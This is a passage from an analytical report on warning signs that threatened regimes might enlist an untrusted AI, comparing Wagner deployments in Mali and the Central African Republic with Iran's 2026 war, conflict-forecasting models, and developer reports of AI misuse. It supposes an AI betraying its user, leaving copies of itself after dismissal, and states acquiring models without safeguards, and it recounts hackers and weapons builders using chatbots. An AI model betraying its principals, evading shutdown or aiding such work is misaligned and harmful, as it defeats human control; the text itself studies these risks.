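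The army and the Africa Corps re-entered Kidal in early October. The FLA said it had withdrawn without a direct fight after heavy Russian air attacks. An analyst quoted in allAfrica's *Junta Forces Retake Strategic Town of Kidal* (2026) called the recapture largely symbolic. RFI's *Mali* (2026) reported that JNIM attacked at least two positions held by the army and the Russians in central Mali on 21 November.

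### Signs before the invitations

The Task Force model would probably have made no forecast for either country, since both were already at war. Coup models did better on Mali, which they ranked among the riskiest countries. They had less basis for a forecast in the Central African Republic, where rebels had overthrown Bozizé and a mutiny was probably not Touadéra's main fear.

The war seemed to be going badly in both countries when their governments brought in foreign fighters, but neither capital was about to fall. Touadéra invited Wagner nearly three years before the rebels attacked Bangui. Goïta's government made its deal four years before the blockade of Bamako and more than four before the April offensive. Both governments hired the fighters while they were insecure, and already had them in place when the danger became acute.

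Neither ruler needed to be desperate to bring in Wagner. Suppose a ruler has an 80% chance of survival alone (p) and a 90% chance with a loyal protector (q). Under the rule 1 − p/q, he accepts the protector if he puts the risk of betrayal below 11%. Rulers could reasonably think the risk from Wagner was that low, and Wagner has not overthrown its host in either country. A warning system that flagged only rulers close to losing power would have flagged both deals years too late. It would also miss a moderately worried ruler who had convinced himself that an AI was safe.

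The clearest warning sign the two cases share is a departing ally. France had ended its operation in the Central African Republic before Touadéra turned to Russia, and it was reducing its forces in Mali when the officers there did the same. Kabul had fallen a month before Mali's talks with Wagner became public, so the officers had a recent example of what could happen when an ally left.

Mali and the Central African Republic are only two cases, and both are known because their rulers accepted foreign fighters. PISM's *Russia's Wagner Group Expanding Influence in Africa*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, reports that Russia also offered support to Nigeria, Niger and Burkina Faso. To estimate how often rulers who lose an ally go on to bring in foreign fighters, a forecaster would also need to count those who lost an ally and then refused such an offer or never received one.

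### Rebels and their backers

Outside helpers also choose whom to support. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) treats foreign support for rebels as a bargain in which a government must offer help and the rebels must accept its conditions. The paper found that moderately strong groups were more likely to get foreign backing than the weakest. A very weak group needs help badly but can offer a backer little in return, while a strong group may attract offers but has less reason to accept a backer's conditions.

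Some invented figures show how this changes a forecast.

| Faction's chance of winning alone | Chance that a backer makes an offer | Chance that the faction accepts | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 6% |

A forecaster who ranked these factions by desperation would watch the first most closely, although the second is more than three times as likely to make a deal.

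An AI might choose its partners differently from a government, which has a limited supply of soldiers and money and is embarrassed by failure. Wagner withdrew from Mozambique in 2019 after about two months, when it had lost at least seven men in ambushes. An AI could send offers to hundreds of factions using few resources, and losing one of them would hardly matter. It would still want something in return, though, and a faction hiding in the desert without electricity or computers has little to give, except perhaps people willing to carry out tasks. An AI may therefore also pass over the weakest groups, so a forecaster should pay most attention to those that are in trouble but still hold a city or a data centre.

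Salehyan and colleagues also found that rebels were more likely to receive foreign support when the government had foreign support of its own. A ruler who enlists an AI may therefore push his enemies to look for one, or make their backers more willing to supply it. Wars tend to be shorter when outside support lets strong rebels strike at a state's vital interests, and longer when it mainly helps rebels survive repression.

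Mali's separatists offer a closer parallel to enlisting an untrusted ally than either government does. In 2012 Tuareg separatists and jihadist groups conquered the north together, but within months the jihadists had driven the separatists out of its main cities. One of the jihadist leaders was Iyad ag Ghali, who now heads JNIM, the FLA's partner in the April 2026 offensive. The FLA draws on the same separatist movement, so its leaders knew of his past betrayal. They still allied with him, perhaps because they judged that the junta and its Russians were the more urgent threat, or that JNIM had changed.

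### Where the comparison fails

Wagner's motives were far easier to understand than an AI's would be. Russia wanted money, minerals and influence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Mercenaries’ Potential Advent to Mali* tied Russia's interest in Mali partly to neighbouring Guinea, which supplies Russia with bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. PISM thought Wagner wanted to repair the reputation it had damaged in Mozambique. A ruler who knows these motives can estimate when his protector will fight for him and when it will leave, but he could learn much less about an AI by asking it what it wanted.

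The Russians also could not do without their hosts. A thousand men cannot govern Mali, and in both countries they needed a recognised government to sign contracts and supply troops. A very capable AI with robots or drones might not need such a government. Wagner's good record of leaving its hosts in office is therefore weak evidence of what such an AI would do, though it could still mislead a ruler who reasons by analogy.

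A ruler can sometimes send a foreign force home, as Wagner's quick exit from Mozambique shows, but in Mali the force changed its name and most of the men stayed. Eledinov thinks neither side can easily end the arrangement in the Central African Republic. Touadéra has nobody else to do the work, and Moscow would have to pay for a presence now funded from the country's resources. Eledinov argues that leaving gets harder each year the arrangement succeeds. An AI running a ruler's communications and drones could become indispensable much faster, and it could leave copies of itself behind after he dismissed it.

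These differences should make an informed ruler warier of an AI than of Wagner, so willingness to hire mercenaries probably overstates willingness to enlist an AI. But an AI would be easier to enlist secretly. Russian fighters wear uniforms and drive camouflaged vehicles through Bangui, and Reuters reported the price of the Malian deal before the first fighters landed in Mali. A ruler who rented access to an AI abroad would leave far fewer signs, and foreign governments might get less than the four months' warning that France had.

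## Iran in 2026: forecasts of collapse and the regime's use of AI

No capable AI was available when Touadéra and Mali's officers looked for protectors. By the time Iran's rulers came under American and Israeli bombing in 2026, anyone with an internet connection could use one, and forecasters had newer tools, including AI systems that make forecasts. Iran is therefore the best test so far of how well outsiders can judge the danger a regime faces, and of what a regime in danger does with AI.

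### From protests to a stand-off

Protests spread across Iran from late December 2025 as its currency collapsed. In January the security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the government cut off the internet. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing the country. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to seize control of the government.

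No uprising followed. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba. In *Four Alternative End States in Iran*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Graeme Herd credits Mojtaba's election to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the regime, because the Assembly's members relied on it for their personal safety.

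A truce began on 8 April, and on 17 June the two countries' presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The truce collapsed on 8 July after new attacks, and low-level fighting has continued since. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran would not reopen the strait until Washington accepted seven conditions. The US military had turned back 163 vessels in its blockade of Iran, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

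Iran's new supreme leader has stayed out of sight. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he did not send even a written message to the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July. There were also signs of a split. Mourners at the funeral chanted "death to the compromiser" at President Masoud Pezeshkian, according to Salem (2026) in *Iran’s hardliners warn of a ‘coup’ as US truce comes under pressure*.

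The regime still held together. At the end of August, Al-Shalchi and Myre (2026) found in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* that it had taken an even harder line. By December, Mojtaba Khamenei was consolidating power, according to Azizi (2026) in *Tehran Games*. Khamenei had put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the IRGC in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, and Rezaei now speaks for him on war and peace.

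Herd attributes the regime's survival partly to its structure. Power is spread across the armed forces, the clergy and the security agencies, and the IRGC trains its units to keep fighting independently if others are destroyed. The research on surrender suggests that the regime also survived because Iranian soldiers under air attack had nobody to surrender to, unlike the Afghan soldiers whose outposts the Taliban had surrounded.

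### Forecasting violence: CAST and VIEWS

According to the *CAST methodology* from ACLED, the conflict monitor, its Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will occur in every country and province over the next six four-week periods. ACLED publishes new forecasts every week, along with accuracy figures for the earlier ones.

CAST's main input is ACLED's own record of violence, which some 150 paid researchers compile. It also uses indicators such as whether peace talks have taken place and infant mortality, which was also in the Task Force's four-variable model. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026) that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict.

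Her example of a success was the Brazilian state of Ceará, where CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings for July 2023. That is impressive, but CAST makes thousands of forecasts like this for single provinces and months, so some would match exactly by luck. The worldwide totals are also an easy test. ACLED (2025) forecast 14,583 violent events for May of that year, and such a total can be nearly right even if many of the country figures are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

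The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which Håvard Hegre leads at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. Hegre told The Economist that nearby resources such as oil or diamonds raise the odds of conflict, because rebels who win can expect to profit from them. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use VIEWS.

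Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UNDP, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once fighting is under way. He thinks all of them are unreliable at predicting new conflicts. He argues that the data often miss what sets off a crisis, since people may tolerate growing inequality for years and then revolt because they come to see it differently.

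His view carries some weight because his own organisation adopted VIEWS, and it fits Kishi's remark. If past violence is the best predictor, a model has little to work with in a country that has had little violence. The distinction also matters for judging a ruler's desperation, because a model that works during a war could cover many of the leaders the Task Force model excluded. But it would forecast the amount of violence, and a government can survive a great deal of it. Even a perfect forecast of the number of explosions in Iran after 28 February would not have shown whether the regime would fall.

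Scognamillo also worries that some regimes may crack down early if a model predicts unrest, whether or not the prediction is right. A public estimate that a ruler is about to fall could have a worse effect, because it might persuade him that his position is desperate.

### Language models as forecasters

A user can get a forecast from a language model without a purpose-built dataset by asking it how likely something is. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested how well this works for armed conflict in 22 countries, including Iran. For each country and month, the question was whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level.

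Nemkova gave two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, only the name of the country and the dates. She compared them with a logistic regression that used 11 measures of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether the trend was rising, but not the country's identity. She trained the regression on the first 60% of each country's months and scored all the methods on the other 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

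Her main measure is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Predicting an escalation every time would score 0.333 here, with perfect recall and 20% precision.

The last two columns of the table cover Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, the four countries with the most English-language news coverage per violent event. These countries had only 5 escalations in 120 cases.

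| Method | F1, all 22 countries | Escalations caught in the four most-covered countries | False alarms there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 | 5 of 5 | 115 |
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.402 | 5 of 5 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 2 of 5 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases, so it missed the war that began in Israel in October 2023. Llama made the opposite mistake in the seven countries with the least coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, predicting escalation every time. Nemkova concludes that the two models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful rather than forecasting what would happen next.

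Giving the models the number of violent events in the previous three months mostly worsened their results. GPT-4o's F1 score fell to 0.168 and Llama's to 0.252. In the four most-covered countries, though, GPT-4o now caught three of the five escalations.

These results are weak evidence about the best forecasters of late 2026, because Nemkova did not let the two models search for news and far stronger models have since replaced them. Her test does show what goes wrong when a model relies on a country's reputation. That mistake would be serious in forecasts about Iran, where the regime had put down one wave of protests after another and its reputation for surviving them was the obvious guide.

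Newer tests let the AI do research. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,417 questions about events that have already happened. AI agents answer them using a library of 15 million documents. The library never changes, so researchers can test new agents under the same conditions. They can also read the reasoning behind each forecast.

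The test measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs, so lower is better. Liptay and colleagues report that their test can detect score differences of 0.004. A forecaster who was about 6 percentage points off the true chance on every question would expect a score about 0.004 worse than a perfectly calibrated one who knew the true chances, because forecasting f when the true chance is p gives an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

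Some of the gains come from simple corrections. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* draws on 11 analyses and finds that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts into one. It also describes a statistical correction that adjusts the confidence of a bot's forecasts based on its past errors. The correction improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, four times the smallest difference that Liptay and colleagues' test can detect.

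Similar corrections help human forecasters. The Good Judgment Project won a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2010, and its volunteers were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the project's 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions. He gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate and updated often, then pushed the average p away from 50% with the formula p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5). An average of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 20% becomes 11%. This helps because each person knows only part of the evidence, which leaves the average too close to 50%.

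The result had an AUC-ROC of 0.985, against 0.81 for Beger and Ward's coup model. The two figures are not comparable, because Martin's includes forecasts made a day before a question closed, when the answer was often clear, while the coup model forecast a year ahead. The more complicated models he tested did slightly worse, but they were built from the same human forecasts, so his study does not show whether people would outperform a model like CAST.

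### How likely was collapse?

The most direct forecast of the Iranian regime's fall came from RAND, an American research organisation. In May 2026, The Economist asked RAND to run its new AI system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), on the question. ISF put the chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 at 20%, higher than many experts would have said.

Anthony Vassalo, who heads RAND's work on prediction technology, called ISF "the better crystal ball". He also said it had made this forecast without classified intelligence and without the human vetting of inputs and answers that government clients normally get. RAND had finished the system only in February, so by May it could hardly have had a record of live forecasts. The Economist's article gives no accuracy figures for ISF and does not explain how it arrived at 20%.

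Others at RAND were more cautious about what forecasts are for. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), published the same week, presents forecasting as a supplement to the methods intelligence analysts already use. RAND has also closed its public platform for forecasting African coups. The platform had 298 scored questions and 3,433 participants, the kind of record ISF still lacks.

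Since the first day of the war, people had also been betting on the regime's fall on Polymarket, a website where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026) compared the prices on 28 February with those on 8 June.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Question | Chance of the regime falling | Result by 5 December |
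|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Polymarket | Will it fall to the US-Israeli operation? | 41% | It survived |
| 28 February | Polymarket | Will it collapse by the end of 2027? | 55% | Still open |
| May | RAND's ISF | Will it collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026? | 20% | In power, with under four weeks left |
| 8 June | Polymarket | Will it fall by the end of June? | 1% | It survived |
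| 8 June | Polymarket | Will it collapse by the end of 2027? | 13% | Still open |

RAND's system implied a much higher monthly risk to the regime than the market did a few weeks later. If the risk was spread evenly, RAND's 20% chance between mid-May and the end of December is about 3% a month, while the market's 13% chance between early June and the end of 2027 is about 0.7% a month. Part of this fourfold gap may come from the wording, since "replaced" could cover changes that the market would not count as a collapse.

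The wording matters because the regime did change. Herd's commentary set out four possible outcomes: a popular revolution, a military dictatorship centred on the IRGC, a negotiated transition under moderates, and civil war. He gave no probabilities, but soon after mid-March he judged that a military dictatorship was becoming more likely, and events since then have mostly supported that judgment. A strict reader could call an IRGC dictatorship a replacement of clerical rule, though Iran still has a supreme leader, the son of the previous one.

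The regime's survival is only slight evidence against the higher estimates, because a 20% chance of collapse still leaves an 80% chance of survival. The market's fall from 55% to 13% in just over three months is more informative, because it shows how far bettors on 28 February had overrated what bombing could do. RUSI's commentary lists the mistaken assumptions that the regime was brittle, that Iranians would protest while under attack, and that air power could bring about a collapse.

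All these forecasts were about the regime rather than its ruler. Ali Khamenei was dead within hours of an attack that the regime survived. According to Azizi, the strike also injured Mojtaba Khamenei and killed his wife and son, and he has since avoided audio and video broadcasts, communicating in writing or through deputies. He could reasonably think that the Islamic Republic will last but that he may not live through the year, a personal risk that the odds of collapse don't measure.

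### What the regime did with AI

The fullest account of Iran's wartime use of AI is Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, which covers January to June. Recorded Future sells intelligence about cyber threats, so it has a commercial reason to make them sound serious. But its main conclusion is modest, namely that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and cheaper without changing its strategy.

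Hackers working for Iran used AI to research targets, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. A group called Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases, then used it on 11 April against an American vehicle-tracking company. But AI did not make up for a lack of skill. The security firm HarfangLab studied a campaign against Iranian activists and found clear traces of AI-written code and signs that the hackers did not understand it well.

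AI probably helped the regime most with propaganda. Explosive Media, a group that told the BBC the Iranian government was a "customer", made videos mocking Trump with Lego figures and needed about 24 hours to produce two minutes of film. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted AI-made memes, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted nearly a billion views of these accounts in 50 days. State media also showed Iranians a leader they could not otherwise see, in an anime-style film where Mojtaba Khamenei finds his father's ring in the rubble and launches missiles at Washington.

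Some of the videos showed crowds of government supporters who did not exist, and people dismissed genuine photographs of pro-government rallies as fakes. This also affects forecasters, because many newer models use social media to estimate public discontent. A regime that can easily invent supporters can make itself look safer than it is, and its opponents can make it look less safe.

Surveillance was the use of AI most closely tied to the regime's survival. Since 2019, Iranian agencies have had FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system that can also work out a person's social connections from camera footage. The police and security services built up other camera systems after the protests of 2022, largely to enforce the rules on women's dress. Recorded Future considers it very likely that the authorities used these tools against the protesters in January. Forbidden Stories, a journalists'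 network that investigated FindFace, did not confirm this directly but quoted an Iranian researcher who thought all the evidence pointed to it.

Nobody has confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield. Before the war, its commanders boasted of AI in their missiles, drones and boats. Once the war started, the IRGC mentioned AI in its statements only as an enemy asset that Iran would attack. Nobody reported finding AI components in the wreckage of Iranian drones between 28 February and 1 June.

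The best reason to suspect that Iran used drones with AI targeting is its military cooperation with Russia. In June 2025, Ukraine shot down a Russian-operated drone of Iranian design with an Nvidia processor that let it recognise targets by itself. Russia reportedly supplied drone parts and tactical advice to Iran during the 2026 war. It may have sent the AI version as well, but the evidence is entirely circumstantial.

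### What AI developers could see

Most outside investigators have to infer the use of AI from what the hackers leave behind. The security firm Group-IB concluded that AI had written part of a malicious program called CHAR because its code contained emojis, which human programmers rarely put in code. The companies that run the models have more direct evidence because they can see what their users type.

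In February 2026, Google reported that the Iranian group APT42 had been using Google's Gemini model to write and debug malicious tools. The hackers had also given Gemini a target's biography and asked it to devise a persona that would win the person's trust. OpenAI had reported in October 2024 that the group CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research the controllers that run industrial equipment. Recorded Future, which quotes both reports, says they fit its conclusion that AI speeds up what Iranian hackers were already doing.

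The developers' evidence supports some of the vendors' findings better than others. Two kinds of evidence agree on CHAR, because Google had also reported that MuddyWater, the group behind it, was experimenting with Gemini. For the campaign that HarfangLab studied, and for one that the security firm Check Point attributed to an IRGC-linked group, the published evidence of AI use is the style of the code.

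The developers' reports show what the hackers asked AI for, but they don't support the stronger claim that it made Iran's attacks more effective. Nobody has measured how much damage the same groups would have done without AI. In May 2026 hackers sabotaged an Israeli refrigeration system in a way that required detailed knowledge of both software and physics, but there is no direct evidence that they used AI.

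OpenAI's report and Iran's use of FindFace both date from well before the war. The regime was already using AI in these ways when it was fairly secure. The war probably led it to use AI more, but the kinds of use hardly changed, so a forecaster could not have inferred desperation from them.

### Was this enlistment?

Almost nothing that Iran is known to have done counts as enlisting an untrusted AI. FindFace and the video generators do narrow jobs and have no goals of their own. Hackers who asked Gemini for help with their code still decided how to use its answers.

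ChatGPT and Gemini partly fit the description of an untrusted AI. Iranian hackers could not count on their obedience, since both can refuse requests and both belong to companies in a country at war with Iran. The hackers also gave them information, such as biographies of their targets. Google and OpenAI discovered what the hackers were doing and disclosed it publicly, which was a betrayal in a sense, but by the companies rather than the models. The hackers had given the models no authority that they could abuse.

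A drone whose AI chose its own targets would be a closer match, because the operator would be leaving the decision to kill to the AI. Even then, the AI would control only one drone for one flight. A government could lose control of an AI that planned the whole campaign, but there is no sign that Iran had one.

The rule used earlier, under which a leader accepts any betrayal risk below 1 − p/q, helps explain why. Suppose Iran's rulers had agreed with Polymarket on 28 February and given the regime a 45% chance of lasting to the end of 2027 (p). If an AI that stayed loyal could have raised this to 90% (q), they would have accepted up to a 50% risk of betrayal. By this report's guess, the AI available to them might have raised it only to 50%, in which case they should have accepted at most a 10% risk. They may have been frightened enough to use a very dangerous AI, but none they could get was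 strong enough to justify the risk.

Several things kept q low. Sanctions and isolation had held back the national AI programme that Ali Khamenei ordered in 2021. American companies controlled the strongest models and could close an account at any time. The regime had cut off the internet for 88 days from 8 January, mainly to control its own people, which also made it harder for its officials to use foreign AI. A leader who will not risk a video broadcast is also unlikely to discuss his plans with a chatbot on an American server.

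Iran also had alternatives to AI that worked. Mines, drones and small boats were enough to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which hurt Iran's enemies more than any AI it could have obtained would have. It could turn to Russia and China for surveillance and weapons, and it understood their motives much better than an AI's.

Even if the regime cannot get a powerful AI, it may still be able to threaten the data centres that its enemies' AI runs in. On 30 November Rezaei warned that Iran would treat the data centres being built in the Gulf states, many with American money, as legitimate targets if the war resumed.

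These limits all applied at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The shortage of capable AI looks the least likely to last. A government can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no foreign company can monitor it or switch it off. If such models had been able to plan a war, Iran's rulers would have had much more reason to use one in March 2026.

Outsiders might not have noticed if Iran's leaders had enlisted AI recklessly. Google and OpenAI can report only on people who use their own services, and the internet blackout hid much of what went on inside Iran. Everything known about the regime's AI comes from leaked records, captured equipment, and activities that had to reach foreigners to work, such as hacking and propaganda. An AI that advised the supreme leader in a bunker would have left none of this evidence.

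## What the cases show about warning of AI enlistment

Iran's rulers could have enlisted an AI in secret, so an outsider who wants a warning has to watch for the conditions that make enlistment likely. A leader must expect defeat and a harsh fate after it, have access to a capable AI, and think its help is worth the risk of betrayal. In the cases so far, forecasters mostly measured the first condition.

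| Case | Forecast | Lead time | Result | Condition measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force model, 1995–2004 | Instability in a given country | Two years | 18 of 21 onsets caught, 7% of alarms right | Expected defeat, loosely |
| IMF coup model, 2020–22 | The 25 countries most at risk | Up to a year | 9 of 10 countries with coups caught, 36% of alarms right | Expected defeat |
| Kabul, August 2021 | Could fall in 90 days | Three to five days | Fell far sooner | Expected defeat |
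| Damascus, 2024 | None close to the event, one in 2011 | 13 years | Fell in eleven days | Expected defeat |
| Germany, 1917–18 | None, but a theory that fits afterwards | None | Its leaders gambled and lost | The leader's fate |
| Russia, autumn 2022 | 50% chance of nuclear use if the army collapsed | Weeks | No collapse and no nuclear use | Willingness to take the risk |
| Mali, 2021 | A deal with Wagner | Four months | The deal went ahead | A protector within reach |
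| Iran, May 2026 | 20% chance of collapse or replacement by the end of the year | Seven months | Still in power on 5 December | Expected defeat |

The American estimate about Russia was the only one that forecast the reckless act itself. The agencies could attempt that forecast because they were listening to Russian commanders and Putin was known to have the weapon. Someone watching for AI enlistment would often have neither advantage. The Malian warning needed no model because it came from people who knew about the talks with Wagner, and it was right about the buyer and the seller.

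Even expected defeat is harder to measure than the table suggests, because a leader may not see the danger he is in, as happened with Ghani. A forecaster could watch for leaders moving family and money abroad, since some of Assad's children were already in Moscow when he fled. But many autocrats do this long before they are in trouble.

### The leader's fate

Much of the evidence about a leader's fate is public, especially court warrants. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Muammar Gaddafi in June 2011, and rebels killed him that October, so one sign that he had nowhere to go was visible almost four months before his death. Forecasters can get a base rate from Goemans's records of what happened to past leaders after their wars.

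Some of the evidence about a ruler's desperation stays secret. Prosecutors kept their charges against Liberia's Charles Taylor sealed for about three months in 2003, and a government that has promised a ruler asylum may not want anyone to know. The ruler also has to believe the promise, and a dictator considering exile today has reason to doubt it, because Nigeria took Taylor in and then gave him up for trial in 2006.

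A leader's personal prospects can also change much faster than the war. A new arrest warrant, or a coup in the country that had offered him refuge, could make a worried ruler desperate in a day, even if nothing changed at the front.

### Which weak regimes can reach a capable AI

The best evidence on access comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users the company caught misusing its model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including Iranian security units and a consultant for Mali's state intelligence service.

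The consultant, who was probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks, and a language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. The platform belongs to Mali's junta, which JNIM has been blockading. It runs local models on local computers, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account ended his programming help but left the junta with the platform.

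A weapons cell in northern Yemen benefited less from Claude. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing guidance software for a rocket, another doing research and a third checking the code. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them too, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

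The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* warns that Iran could avoid this kind of monitoring by running an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) on its own computers.

Open-weight models are several months behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. It also reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped, for roughly $1,000 each. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. The British government's AI safety institute put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

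If the gap holds, a forecaster can roughly estimate when a regime could gain a given AI ability. For example, by about the middle of 2027, a regime with enough computers could use a downloaded model to do whatever a leading company's public model can do in December 2026. The gap is an average over test scores, though, and some abilities may take longer to spread. The estimates would also no longer hold if the Chinese labs stopped publishing their models' weights.

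The gap is short partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says seven Chinese labs have done this to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One was Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, before releasing that model Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's best-guarded public model, gave up, and moved to older or less protected ones, including another American company's. Anthropic competes with these labs and gains if governments restrict them, but it gives specific dates, accounts and methods. If it is right, one company's safeguards do little to slow the spread of an ability that a rival leaves unguarded. Anthropic also says safeguards don't pass to the copy, so a regime would get much of the skill without the refusals.

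Computing power still limits what a poor regime can do with AI. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of a year earlier or less, so almost any government could run one copy of a fairly strong model. Running thousands of copies to talk to garrisons or steer drones would require a data centre, which is much easier to spot, though the regime could rent one abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes an American rule of 16 November that makes chip exporters and foreign data centres check who owns or controls their customers. Those checks, if companies carry them out, would show who is trying to buy computing power through a third country.

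Theft of model weights would be the hardest route to detect, because copying a model leaves the original in place. The first sign might be a regime doing something that no published model could do.

On this evidence, regimes in trouble can already get AI that helps them spy, hack and write weapons software. None of Anthropic's cases shows a government giving an AI command of its forces, and Recorded Future found no such case in Iran. The third condition is therefore partly met, and the lag suggests it will be met more fully every six months.

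### Whether the leader would trust it

Forecasters have the least evidence about the fourth condition. Officials' statements about handing decisions to machines are the most obvious evidence, and they are unreliable, as the Iranian commanders' unconfirmed boasts about AI weapons show. A government's promise to always keep humans in control might be equally misleading.

The systems a government builds are better evidence than its officials' statements. Analysts could place each system on a four-level scale: AI that only gives advice, AI that acts after a human approves, AI that acts alone while a human can still stop it, and AI that nobody can stop in time. A regime that moves up this scale while losing a war would deserve attention, whatever its officials say.

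Lakana 360 shows how easily such evidence can be misread. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records the platform uses, and the operator had that check removed from the part that writes the dossiers. The change frees the intelligence service from the judges but gives the model no new authority over the service. Although it looks like the loss of a human approval, it is therefore weak evidence of whether Goïta would trust an AI with his survival.

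According to Anthropic, a group of freelance developers in Russia went further and used Claude to design a swarm of attack drones in which a small onboard language model could choose targets, including people, and order detonation without human involvement. They tested the code in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that they were not a Russian state entity, so their willingness to let a model make these decisions doesn't show whether Putin would.

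Expert opinion is little help in predicting how he would judge the risk of betrayal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs of one. Two rulers in the same position might reasonably decide differently if their advisers read different experts.

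### A combined watch list

Put together, the signs look like this.

| Condition | What to watch | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| He expects defeat | Surrenders spreading as a foreign protector leaves, or the ruler's family and money moving abroad | He may not believe the bad news |
| He expects a harsh fate | Warrants, the fate of earlier rulers, governments willing to take him and keep him | Charges and asylum offers can be secret |
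| A capable AI is within reach | Chips, rented data centres, the ability of open-weight models, developers' reports of misuse | Downloaded or stolen models leave few traces |
| He thinks the help is worth the risk | Decisions that no longer need human approval | Officials boast, and some approvals have nothing to do with trust in AI |

About 7% of the Task Force model's alarms were right. Suppose that 20% of the leaders behind those correct alarms face a harsh fate, that 10% can reach a capable AI, and that the two are unrelated. The chance that an alarm is correct and its leader meets both conditions is then 0.07 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0014, or about one in 700. The model raised about 25 alarms a year in its test, so it would correctly flag such a leader roughly once in 28 years.

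Suppose the forecaster can see directly who faces a harsh fate and who can reach an AI, and drops every other alarm. If those shares are the same among the false alarms, 2% of the alarms are left, about one every two years, and one in 14 of them is right. This filtering does not identify any additional desperate leaders, but outsiders no longer have to worry about the other 98% of alarms.

In practice, analysts would make mistakes about who has access. Suppose they identify 90% of the leaders who can reach an AI but also wrongly suspect 10% of those who can't. Because only 10% of leaders have access, half of the suspects would not have it, and the list would be correct roughly one time in 29, instead of one in 14 with perfect observation.

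Neither figure accounts for whether the leader would accept an AI's help. If a quarter of those who met the first three conditions would accept, one entry in 57 on the clean list would lead to enlistment. Nobody has any data on the actual fraction.

The assumption that the two conditions are unrelated could be wrong in either direction. An isolated dictator may have few places to flee to and few chips, which would make the full combination rarer. The combination would be more common if regimes with large security services tend to have both AI for surveillance and a record that interests prosecutors. The 7% is also only a rough stand-in for expected defeat, and it leaves out countries already in crisis.

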